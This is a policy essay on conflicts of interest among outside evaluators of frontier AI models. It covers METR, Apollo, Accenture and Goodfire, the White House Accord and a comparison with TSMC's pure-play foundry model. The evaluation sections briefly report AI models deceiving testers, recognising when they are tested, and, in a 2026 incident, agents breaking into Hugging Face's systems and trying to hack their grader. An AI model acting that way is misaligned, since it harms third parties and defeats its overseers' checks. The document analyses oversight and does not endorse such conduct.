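# Should AI Safety Evaluators Be Barred from Building or Investing in Frontier Models?

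## What outside evaluators do and what independence means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These frontier AI companies sell access to models that can write software, answer hard scientific questions and work for hours on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities are also dangerous. A model that can help a hospital find security holes in its network can also help an intruder find them.

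The companies test their own models for such dangers, but they stand to gain from a favourable result, which is a reason to want a second opinion. Outside evaluators are private or public organisations that provide one by testing the models or practices of a frontier AI company they are not part of. METR, a nonprofit in California, comes up most often in public debate. Others include SecureBio, which concentrates on biological risks, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A second opinion is worth little if the evaluator has a reason to distort it, and one proposed safeguard is to bar evaluators from building frontier models or investing in the companies that do.

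### What evaluators test

Much of the work is testing for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. The evaluator cannot let the model carry out the harmful act, so it builds tasks that resemble the act, gives the model the tools a criminal would have, and records how far the model gets. The evaluator also uses prompts, tools or extra training to find the most that a model can do, which is called elicitation. Without elicitation, a model may fail a task only because it was poorly instructed, and the evaluator will report that an ability is absent when a determined user could bring it out.

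Realistic tasks are hard to make. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build the test responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

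Evaluators also look for misbehaviour, meaning things a model does that neither its developer nor its user wanted. A model may cheat on a task, deceive the person who set it, or attack a computer system that nobody asked it to touch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have begun to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models, during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated the incident.

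Evaluators also test safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that catches a model acting outside its instructions, by trying to get past them. An evaluator may also examine the company itself, checking whether it follows its own safety rules and whether its published account of the risks fits the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no test of a finished model could reveal. Work of this sort calls for an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company with more access than an ordinary customer has and, in some cases, close to what an employee has.

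An AI company can use an evaluation's results to delay a release or repair a safeguard. Officials, customers and the public use them to judge claims they cannot check themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as the company allows. Readers who doubt the company can consult the evaluator's report, but they have no similar way to check the report itself.

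### From informal pilots to the White House Accord

Outside testing of frontier models began on a small scale. In early 2023 a team called ARC Evals, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could gather resources, copy themselves to other computers and become hard to shut down. It concluded that the versions it tried could not. OpenAI did not give the team the final version of GPT-4 or the ability to train it further. ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, later that year. Because some people had mistaken the pilots for audits, METR clarified in 2024 that it had not audited the companies and did not claim to be providing adequate oversight of them. An auditor normally works to a set standard and can demand the records it needs, whereas ARC Evals had worked with whatever the companies chose to offer.

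Access was still voluntary in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and even tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

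The plan's first step was for each frontier AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. The later steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, depend on it. A company that slows down when its competitors don't will fall behind, so it needs evidence that they have slowed too, and it can hardly inspect them itself. Under an agreement to slow down, each company would rely on evaluators' findings about its competitors.

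Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also backed the call for a slower pace, according to Wheatley (2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

On September 29 President Donald Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump had adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

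1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

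The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in it that leaves open turning the steps into law later. The signatories and some of the president's circle read the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

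The accord also asks for less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring a firm to review its controls periodically, which is much less than having a team on site with an employee's access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the agreements plausibly met the accord, but judged them weaker than Altman's pledge. Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access in October. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators a central element of legislation, which would require a legal definition of who qualifies as an embedded evaluator.

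### Why independence became a public issue

When outside testing was an informal favour between researchers, few people had reason to ask whom the testers were close to. That changed with the September pledges, because no law was in prospect and evaluators were about to become the main outside check on the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) found that some White House officials and AI executives already thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much money and many people into AI safety. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

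The suggestions Curi collected show how hard it is to find evaluators who are both independent and expert. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and an established contractor like it has fewer personal ties to AI researchers. But people in the industry replied that the research community is small, and that those who have worked at frontier AI companies are well suited to judge what the models can do. Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These companies would have the skill, but they would be judging their competitors.

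A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes others an honest judgement also has an interest that the judgement could help or harm. Having a conflict does not imply wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one even if the verdict is fair, and the usual response is to replace the judge without inquiring into motives.

Two kinds of conflict matter for evaluators. In a rivalry conflict, the evaluator competes with the company it tests, or has a stake in a competitor, and could gain by harming that company, for example with an unfairly harsh report, or by using its secrets. Musk's proposal would build this conflict into every review. When Anthropic removed material from METR's October assessment, it said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff had seen that information. If METR had been training its own frontier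 model, Anthropic would have been giving research secrets to a competitor, and would presumably have refused.

In a dependence conflict, the evaluator needs something from the company it tests and could lose it by reporting bad news. It may need a fee, or just access to the next model. Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Owning shares in the tested company creates the same pressure, since a damaging report could lower their price. Dependence encourages leniency, while rivalry encourages severity or misuse of what the evaluator learns, so a rule that addresses one may not address the other. Under Anthropic's criteria, which deal mainly with leniency, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it for money or operations. An evaluator testing Anthropic's models could meet both conditions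 while owning a large stake in OpenAI.

Financial auditing has long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if nothing improper influences its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that nothing does. Since nobody can directly observe what influences an evaluator's judgement, rules for auditors rely heavily on appearance and forbid certain relationships outright, whether or not they affect the auditor's judgement in a given case.

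By that standard METR is open to criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and under such a rule METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face episode is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. This answer bears on independence in fact, and the ties do not show that METR softened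 a finding. Sceptical readers may still discount the report, however, and it would then do little of what the September pledges require of it.

### What a bar would forbid

A bar on building and a bar on investing are separate rules, and a legislature, a standards body or the companies themselves could adopt one without the other. Either rule could apply only to the evaluating organisation or also to its staff and funders.

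| Whom the bar covers | Bar on building | Bar on investing |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator itself | It may not train frontier models, for itself or for a client | It may not own shares in a frontier AI company or accept them as payment |
| Its staff | They may not also work for a frontier AI company | They must sell any shares they hold, including those earned in an earlier job |
| Its funders | It may not take money from a company that trains frontier models | It may not take money from donors or investors who own shares in such a company |

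The top row is the weakest version of the bar, and the rows below it are much stricter. Forbidding an evaluator's funders to build frontier models would outlaw the simplest way to pay for an evaluation, which is charging the company that wants one. Forbidding funders to invest in frontier models would require an evaluator to know what its donors own. The bar would also need to define "building". Training a frontier model clearly counts, but some elicitation work also teaches people how to get more out of a model, so a strict enough definition would prohibit the testing that the bar is meant to protect.

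Barring evaluators from building or investing in frontier models is a structural separation, which means one organisation may not hold both roles, however honest its people are. Milder rules allow both roles and manage the conflict, for instance by recusal, which keeps a person with a conflict out of a particular evaluation. Separation is simpler to check and harder to evade. It is aimed at rivalry between evaluators and developers, and it addresses evaluators' dependence on developers only when that dependence comes from shares or, in the widest version of the rule, from funding. An evaluator that builds no models, owns no shares in developers and takes no company's money would still need Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission to see the company's next model.

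## The pure-play foundry and how far the comparison holds

A company that designs chips but owns no factory must hand its designs to a manufacturer, much as a frontier AI company must show an embedded evaluator things it would hide from competitors. Most of this manufacturing work now goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a "pure-play foundry", which means it makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own. TSMC adopted this separation decades ago to avoid competing with its customers, though no law required it. TSMC is the obvious precedent for an evaluator that promises never to build models, but evaluators differ from foundries in ways that limit the comparison.

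### How chip making separated from chip design

For the chip industry's first decades, companies that designed chips usually also made them in their own factories, or fabs. Some also manufactured for others. In the late 1950s Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, ran a production line at Texas Instruments that made transistors for IBM, which had designed them but didn't want to produce them in volume. Chang recalled in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007) that he enjoyed this custom work far more than making standard parts.

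Most manufacturers treated outside orders as a way to keep idle machines busy. According to Hutcheson (2017), in *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980’s*, they accepted these orders in a downturn and dropped them as soon as the market recovered, because they earned far more from their own chips. Hutcheson adds that some became known for copying customers' designs and selling the copies as their own products.

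Two other changes made a new kind of manufacturer possible. The cost of a fab rose from less than $10 million in the 1970s to about $100 million by 1987, more than venture capitalists could put into a start-up. Meanwhile, engineers who had previously cut the patterns by hand could use new software to design a chip without taking part in its manufacture. Small companies could now design chips that they couldn't afford to make. Hutcheson doubts that TSMC would have been so successful without all three pressures, so distrust of the older manufacturers is only part of the explanation.

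TSMC began in February 1987 with $220 million. By Chang's account, the Taiwanese government put in 48%, the Dutch electronics company Philips 27%, and about a dozen Taiwanese investors the rest, most of them under government pressure. The largest of these investors asked how a newcomer could compete with American, Japanese and Korean chip makers. Chang answered that it wouldn't try to, because those companies did foundry work "just to fill their fab", while TSMC would do only foundry work. Its survival was in doubt for about four years. Its early orders came from big manufacturers such as IBM, Intel and Motorola. It grew rapidly only in the 1990s, through orders from "fabless" companies, which designed chips but owned no factories. One was Nvidia, which had about 100 employees when its chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, met Chang in 1997.

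TSMC has put its promise in writing many times. It said in its 2015 annual report that it "does not design, manufacture or market semiconductor products under its own brand name", which ensures that it does not compete directly with its customers. TSMC has given up selling finished chips of its own, but it still does some design work. According to its 2025 annual report, it has a library of around 93,000 reusable design components, some developed in-house, which customers can build into their chips.

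### Manufacturers that also sell their own chips

Samsung makes chips for other companies and sells its own memory chips, processors and phones. The Investor's *New customers, stronger yields, TSMC constraints lift profit hopes* reports long-standing doubts about whether large technology companies would trust a competitor to make their most advanced chips.

Apple had more reason for doubt than most, because Samsung, the only manufacturer of its phones' main processors, also sold competing phones. By 2014 Apple was moving orders to TSMC to depend less on its rival, according to MacRumors' *Samsung Manufacturing Issues Reportedly Overblown, May Split A8 Production with TSMC* (2014). Apple also believed that Samsung had infringed its patents. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC and Samsung Face Final Showdown Over Apple Chip Manufacturing* describes more than three years of checks and trial production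 before Apple committed to TSMC. TSMC required employees and partners to sign confidentiality agreements and installed firewalls between its fabs. It also loaded some printers with paper containing metal, so that detectors would catch anyone carrying a printed design out of the building.

Apple nevertheless went back to Samsung for part of its next order, and the iPhone 6s used processors from both manufacturers. Fortune (2015) described the decision as surprising, given the companies' "heated rivalry". TSMC's version performed as well as Samsung's or slightly better, and Apple then gave TSMC all its orders. SamMobile (2026) attributes the final break to worries about both heat and the security of Apple's designs. Rivalry clearly mattered to Apple, but this episode does not show how much it mattered compared with the quality of the chips.

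In 2026 a shortage of factory space has made customers less particular about who makes their chips. TSMC held 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter and Samsung 5.9%, according to Moon (2026), *Why TSMC’s capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung’s foundry*. But TSMC's advanced production lines were full, and a semiconductor professor told Moon that customers now had to ask "who else can actually make the chip when they need it." Taiwan Sun's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins* lists Nvidia and Tesla as Samsung customers, with Tesla's eight-year contract worth about $16.5 billion. Tesla makes cars, so it has less to fear from Samsung than a phone maker would.

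Intel has had more trouble finding customers. It did not sign an outside customer for 18A, its newest manufacturing process, until November 2026, five years into its effort to rival TSMC, and it did not name that customer (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Apple has reportedly agreed to use Intel as well, but the Trump administration reportedly pressed it to do so during tariff talks (eWeek, 2026, *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry*). The US government owns about 10% of Intel, so it had a financial interest in the outcome (Axios, 2026, *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple*). MacRumors (2026) attributes Apple's earlier reluctance to Intel's lagging technology and the two companies' history, which included repeated delays to the Intel chips in Apple's computers, and does not mention any fear of copying.

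Intel still designs and sells chips, but it has set up what it calls a "foundry-like relationship" between its factories and its product units. Like recusal at an evaluator, this arrangement leaves both roles in one organisation and relies on an internal barrier between them. Outside customers have to take Intel's word that the barrier works, whereas TSMC's customers have no competing product unit to worry about.

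Yole Group explains TSMC's lead largely by pooling, without reference to trust. As fabs became more expensive, the advantage went to companies that could fill them with orders from many customers. The two explanations are compatible, because competing designers will share a factory more readily if its owner competes with none of them. Still, customers have not always insisted on separation. They have given secrets to a competitor when it was the best supplier or the only one with spare capacity. Frontier AI companies might likewise accept an evaluator that built its own models if nobody else had the necessary skill.

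### Why customers believe the promise

Any manufacturer could promise not to compete with its customers. TSMC's promise is credible because of the position TSMC is in, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A foundry cannot make a chip without the design, so it learns secrets that its customers' competitors would like to have.
2. If it sold its own chips, it could profit from those secrets by copying them. It could also reserve its best production slots for itself.
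3. A foundry that gives up its own chips has no product to improve with a stolen design, and no reason to want a customer's product to fail.
4. If it broke the promise, outsiders would notice and customers would take their orders elsewhere.

The fourth point makes the promise credible. TSMC could not secretly sell a chip under its own brand, and nearly all its income comes from the companies it would compete against. It had 534 customers in 2025, and the two largest supplied 19% and 17% of its revenue. Customers' threat to leave is weaker when other factories are full or technically behind, but a customer that felt betrayed could still start moving its orders to Samsung or Intel.

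Customers need different protection against breaches that are harder to detect. If a TSMC employee passed Apple's design to another customer, nothing would appear on sale under TSMC's name, and Apple might never find out. That is why Apple spent so long inspecting TSMC's security. The promise not to compete removes TSMC's main motive for misusing a design, but locks, firewalls and contracts are still needed to guard against the remaining risks.

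### Where an evaluator differs

Like a foundry, an embedded evaluator learns the secrets of the companies it works with, as METR did at Anthropic. An evaluator that tests a released model with an ordinary customer's access learns far less, and a competitor could buy the same access, so the case for separation is strongest for embedded evaluators. But a company that distrusts its evaluator can withhold some of the evidence and still get a report, whereas a foundry needs the whole design to make a chip. The public may then get a less thorough report without knowing why.

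An evaluator that trained frontier models would also be tempted to misuse its customers' secrets, as would a foundry that designed its own chips. But the evaluator could also harm competitors by writing unfairly harsh reports about their models. A foundry's customer can test faulty chips and prove the fault, whereas an AI company would find it harder to prove that a report was unfair, since the dispute may depend on how the evaluator set up a test or interpreted an ambiguous result. On this point, the argument for keeping evaluators out of development is stronger than the argument for keeping foundries out of chip design.

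Giving up development would remove that temptation. It would also help with the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed, since competing companies are more likely to admit the same evaluator if it competes with none of them, just as competing chip designers share TSMC's factories.

An evaluator that builds nothing can still profit from a company's success or failure if it owns shares. The chip industry offers little guidance on this, because the pure-play promise covers what a foundry sells and does not cover ownership. Philips, itself a chip maker, held more than a quarter of TSMC at the start and, by Hutcheson's account, was looking for an alternative to building more fabs. Samsung, which supplies chips to Anthropic, took part in an Anthropic funding round in 2026, according to Taiwan Sun. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that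 some of Intel's foundry customers are considering buying shares in Intel to secure future production.

Chang did oppose letting customers buy part of a particular fab, but for a practical reason. A customer with 20% of a fab would be entitled to 20% of its output, and a fixed share might not match changing demand. Nvidia's sales, for example, had once grown about fivefold in a year. The industry did not see this kind of ownership as a conflict of interest, presumably because a shareholder cannot make a bad chip work, although one could make a bad safety report read better. The foundry model therefore offers no precedent for barring evaluators from investing in frontier models.

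Separation between organisations also does little to stop employees from taking what they know to a rival. Liang Mengsong, a senior TSMC engineer, left for Samsung, and TSMC and the Taiwanese press blamed the move when Samsung pulled ahead in manufacturing technology. TSMC won a court order in Taiwan against Liang's employment at Samsung, The Asia Business Daily reports, but Samsung had already benefited by then. An evaluator could likewise keep its own promise and still lose a company's secrets when an employee leaves.

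The comparison fails most seriously over dependence conflict. A foundry is supposed to please its customers. Chang told Huang that he judged the managers of TSMC's fabs by how many complaints he received about them, and that a manager with unhappy customers was "in big trouble" however much money the fab made. TSMC still hires outside consultants to survey customer satisfaction every year. This makes sense for a factory, because the customer is the one who suffers if the chips are bad. But if an evaluator judged its staff by complaints from the companies they tested, the staff would soon learn to write mild reports. The pure-play promise doesn't prevent this, and an evaluator that copied the rest of TSMC's business culture would make it worse.

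Most of the officials and members of the public whom an evaluator protects are not its customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere if it softens a report. The frontier AI companies can leave, but they have much more reason to leave a harsh evaluator than a lenient one. There are also very few of these companies, so an evaluator that lost access at one would lose a large part of its field. TSMC, by contrast, has 534 customers, and losing one would usually do it no serious damage.

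Outsiders would also struggle to detect a softened finding, because a report that omits a worrying result looks just like a report on a model that produced none. By contrast, an evaluator could hardly train a frontier model unnoticed, given the computing power and staff it would need, and the companies it tested would have good reason to shut it out once they heard. TSMC was likewise able to confirm that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, had copied its technology, and it sued and obtained $200 million and a 10% stake in SMIC.

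### What evaluators could borrow from foundries

The single line of business is the simplest feature to copy. An evaluator that only evaluates has no other product that a company's secrets could improve or that a damaging report could help sell. TSMC's example also suggests keeping the rule simple. TSMC can develop thousands of design components without alarming its customers because it doesn't sell its own chips. A comparable rule would let an evaluator build tests and elicitation tools but forbid it to train or sell a frontier model, although some work would fall close to the line.

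Outsiders must also be able to detect a breach. TSMC's customers can check what it sells without knowing its motives. An evaluator could allow a similar check by disclosing its owners, its shareholdings and any models it trains. This would show whether it had become a developer or invested in one. But someone would need to see the evidence behind its reports or repeat its tests to tell whether it had become timid.

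The last requirement is an income that depends on keeping the promise, and evaluators cannot copy TSMC's version directly. TSMC's customers would leave if it began to compete with them. An evaluator paid by frontier AI companies would have the same incentive to keep its promise, but those companies could also withhold their fees after an unwelcome report. METR takes no money from them, so its donors would need to provide the incentive, for example by making their grants conditional on its staying out of development. An evaluator should lose its funding if it starts building frontier models, but not for angering a company that builds them.

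## How existing evaluators are owned, paid and restricted

The best-known outside evaluators include nonprofits, companies and government offices, and a rule written for one kind may not cover another's conflicts of interest. METR and Transluce are nonprofits with no shareholders, so no frontier AI company can buy a stake in them. Apollo Research, Goodfire and the consulting firm Accenture are companies and can sell shares to investors. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are part of government departments and rely mainly on public money.

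Their work also differs. Transluce investigates how models behave and builds tools for doing so. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Accenture tests models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent.

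| Evaluator | Legal form and owners | Who pays | Other business | Written rules on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit, no shareholders | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Technical advice to governments | No money from AI companies or donations from frontier company employees; accepts free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Organisations that commission its work, at market rates | Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents | No pay that depends on results; no investments or separate grants from organisations it tests; recusal |
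| Transluce | US nonprofit, no shareholders | Took no payment from OpenAI for its 2026 pilot; OpenAI covers computing | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents | Its own independence policy; reports its working conditions under AEF-1 |
| Goodfire | Private company; Anthropic invested in 2025 | Investors and clients | A platform for analysing the inside of models | AEF-1 would require disclosure of a competitor's stake |
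| Accenture (Faculty) | Unit of a consulting firm listed on the stock market | Anthropic, for its evaluations of Anthropic | Helping businesses and governments use AI, including Claude | Anthropic's criteria: no equity in Anthropic and no dependence on it |
| AI Security Institute | Part of Britain's technology department | The government; companies have supported a research fund it runs | Research grants | Rules on civil servants' outside interests |
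| CAISI | Part of the US Department of Commerce | Congress | Technical standards; liaison with industry | Federal rules on officials' financial interests |

### Donations or fees

METR does not charge the companies it tests. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR, its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

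METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder previously wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so under the old rule METR's income could have risen and fallen with the value of the companies it tested. The new rule removes that link, but it also excludes donors who understand METR's work and can afford to support it.

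METR says it refuses company money because independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. But refusing the money makes hiring harder. METR has to judge increasingly complex arguments about how a company trained a model and made it safe, which takes people who could otherwise work at a frontier AI company. A donor-funded evaluator must therefore match those companies' salaries using donations. The founder's post described pay at those companies as "skyrocketing" and said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree.

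METR accurately states that it takes no money from AI companies, but they do give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they meter and bill the use of their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies are covering costs that it would otherwise have to pay from donations. The founder's post listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives".

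Apollo Research began much as METR did but has moved in the opposite direction. It started with eight researchers and engineers and a fiscal sponsor, the charity Rethink Priorities, which gave it a legal home and handled its donations. Apollo Research estimated at the time that it was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a start-up grant of $1,535,480. In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests.

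Apollo Research generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the aim is to build a lasting evaluation industry, modelled on larger and older ones, in which evaluators are properly paid. Apollo considers fees the right arrangement for now but allows that other mechanisms may be better once the field has matured.

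Apollo's policy limits the harm that fees might do by ruling out work where payment depends on the outcome. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test, so it takes money from them only for contracted work. An investment would last longer than a contract for a defined job, and would make the tested company a part-owner of Apollo, with an interest in how it was run and perhaps a say in it.

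Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. As worded, this rule has the same gap as Anthropic's criteria, since a researcher who owned OpenAI shares could still test Anthropic's models. Apollo's limit on investments would stop OpenAI from buying part of Apollo, but it would not stop a venture fund with a large holding in OpenAI from doing so. This gap matters more now because Apollo was still under its sponsor when it published the policy and has since become a company that can sell shares.

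Apollo could earn income from product sales as well as fees. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* describes Watcher, a tool Apollo is building to monitor AI agents that write software. Strong sales to ordinary businesses would make Apollo less dependent on the few companies that commission evaluations. But if Watcher's main buyers are frontier AI companies, Apollo will need their goodwill as a supplier as well as an evaluator.

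Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI falls between METR's and Apollo's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project, starting in December 2026, to examine how OpenAI tests its own models for deception and other misbehaviour. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so it can veto its examiners even though it doesn't pay them.

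An evaluator's nonprofit status also doesn't show where its donors' money comes from. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 for letting evaluators take money from donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires and their foundations. Such a donor is less involved in the evaluator's work than a paying client and may not know what a forthcoming report will contain. Still, readers cannot judge whether the donor's holdings matter unless someone discloses them.

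### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Accenture's agreement with Anthropic involves far more money than evaluators have usually had. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) announced that Faculty would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and to assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, about 650 times the grant that helped start Apollo.

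The $1 billion is planned investment by each side, not the price of a contract. But Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in its announcement, saying that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that money from a common pool or from government would be better. Several companies would pay into a pool and somebody else would choose the evaluators, so a company that disliked a report could not cut off the fee. Neither a pool nor a government scheme exists yet, according to Stanciuc.

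Anthropic added that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. The two companies will therefore decide this largely between themselves, at least at first. A pool could later take over the payments, but by then Accenture might have spent years building a business around the existing arrangement, and it would have little reason to welcome a change that made it compete for the work.

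Accenture was already a major customer of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which Anthropic described as a practice built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on the model. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture pays to use Claude and earns fees by helping clients adopt it, while Anthropic pays Accenture to look for Claude's faults.

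A damaging report could therefore lose Accenture consulting work even if Anthropic accepted it without complaint, because clients might postpone projects that use Claude. Pooled funding would not solve this problem, because it would replace Anthropic's fee but not change the consulting practice. A ban on building frontier models would not help either, since the conflict comes from selling services based on someone else's model.

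Accenture has other AI suppliers. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a week before the December agreement, to train its staff on ChatGPT Enterprise and build the technology into their work. A dispute with Anthropic would therefore do Accenture less harm, but Accenture also has a commercial interest in the success of one of Anthropic's main competitors.

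Whether Accenture is financially independent enough to meet Anthropic's criteria depends on which part of the firm is considered. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of that revenue, so Accenture could easily absorb the loss of the contract. Faculty is much smaller, and its managers could lose a large part of their business. Those managers, not Accenture's shareholders, will oversee the people who write the reports.

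Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because Accenture's programmers use Claude Code so widely. Switching to another company's tool would be possible but would take time and money. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice and can bring that knowledge to the tests. This knowledge is connected to Accenture's commercial work, so a firm with no AI clients would have fewer conflicts but would also lack this experience.

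### A competitor's stake in Goodfire

In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A, typically a start-up's first large round of venture funding. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire one of its four outside assessors, so an evaluator of OpenAI has taken money from one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Bak-Coleman drew attention to the connection. He notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

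Goodfire's researchers will use its software to examine the inside of OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training runs, so they may learn things about OpenAI's methods that Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, would find valuable. Shareholders are not normally entitled to a client's secrets, and Goodfire would damage its own business by passing them on. But OpenAI has to rely on contracts and internal controls to protect its information, as Apple did when Samsung made its chips.

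OpenAI could have learned of Anthropic's investment before signing, because Goodfire had announced it publicly. OpenAI's decision to go ahead suggests that it thought the risk was manageable or Goodfire's skills were hard to find elsewhere. OpenAI can decide what risk to take with its own secrets, but outsiders also need to know whether a part-owner's interests might influence what Goodfire publishes.

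OpenAI may also have influence over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, believing it could be more valuable in other ways. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if OpenAI remained interested, Goodfire's owners would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, and Anthropic would receive part of the price in a sale if it still held a stake.

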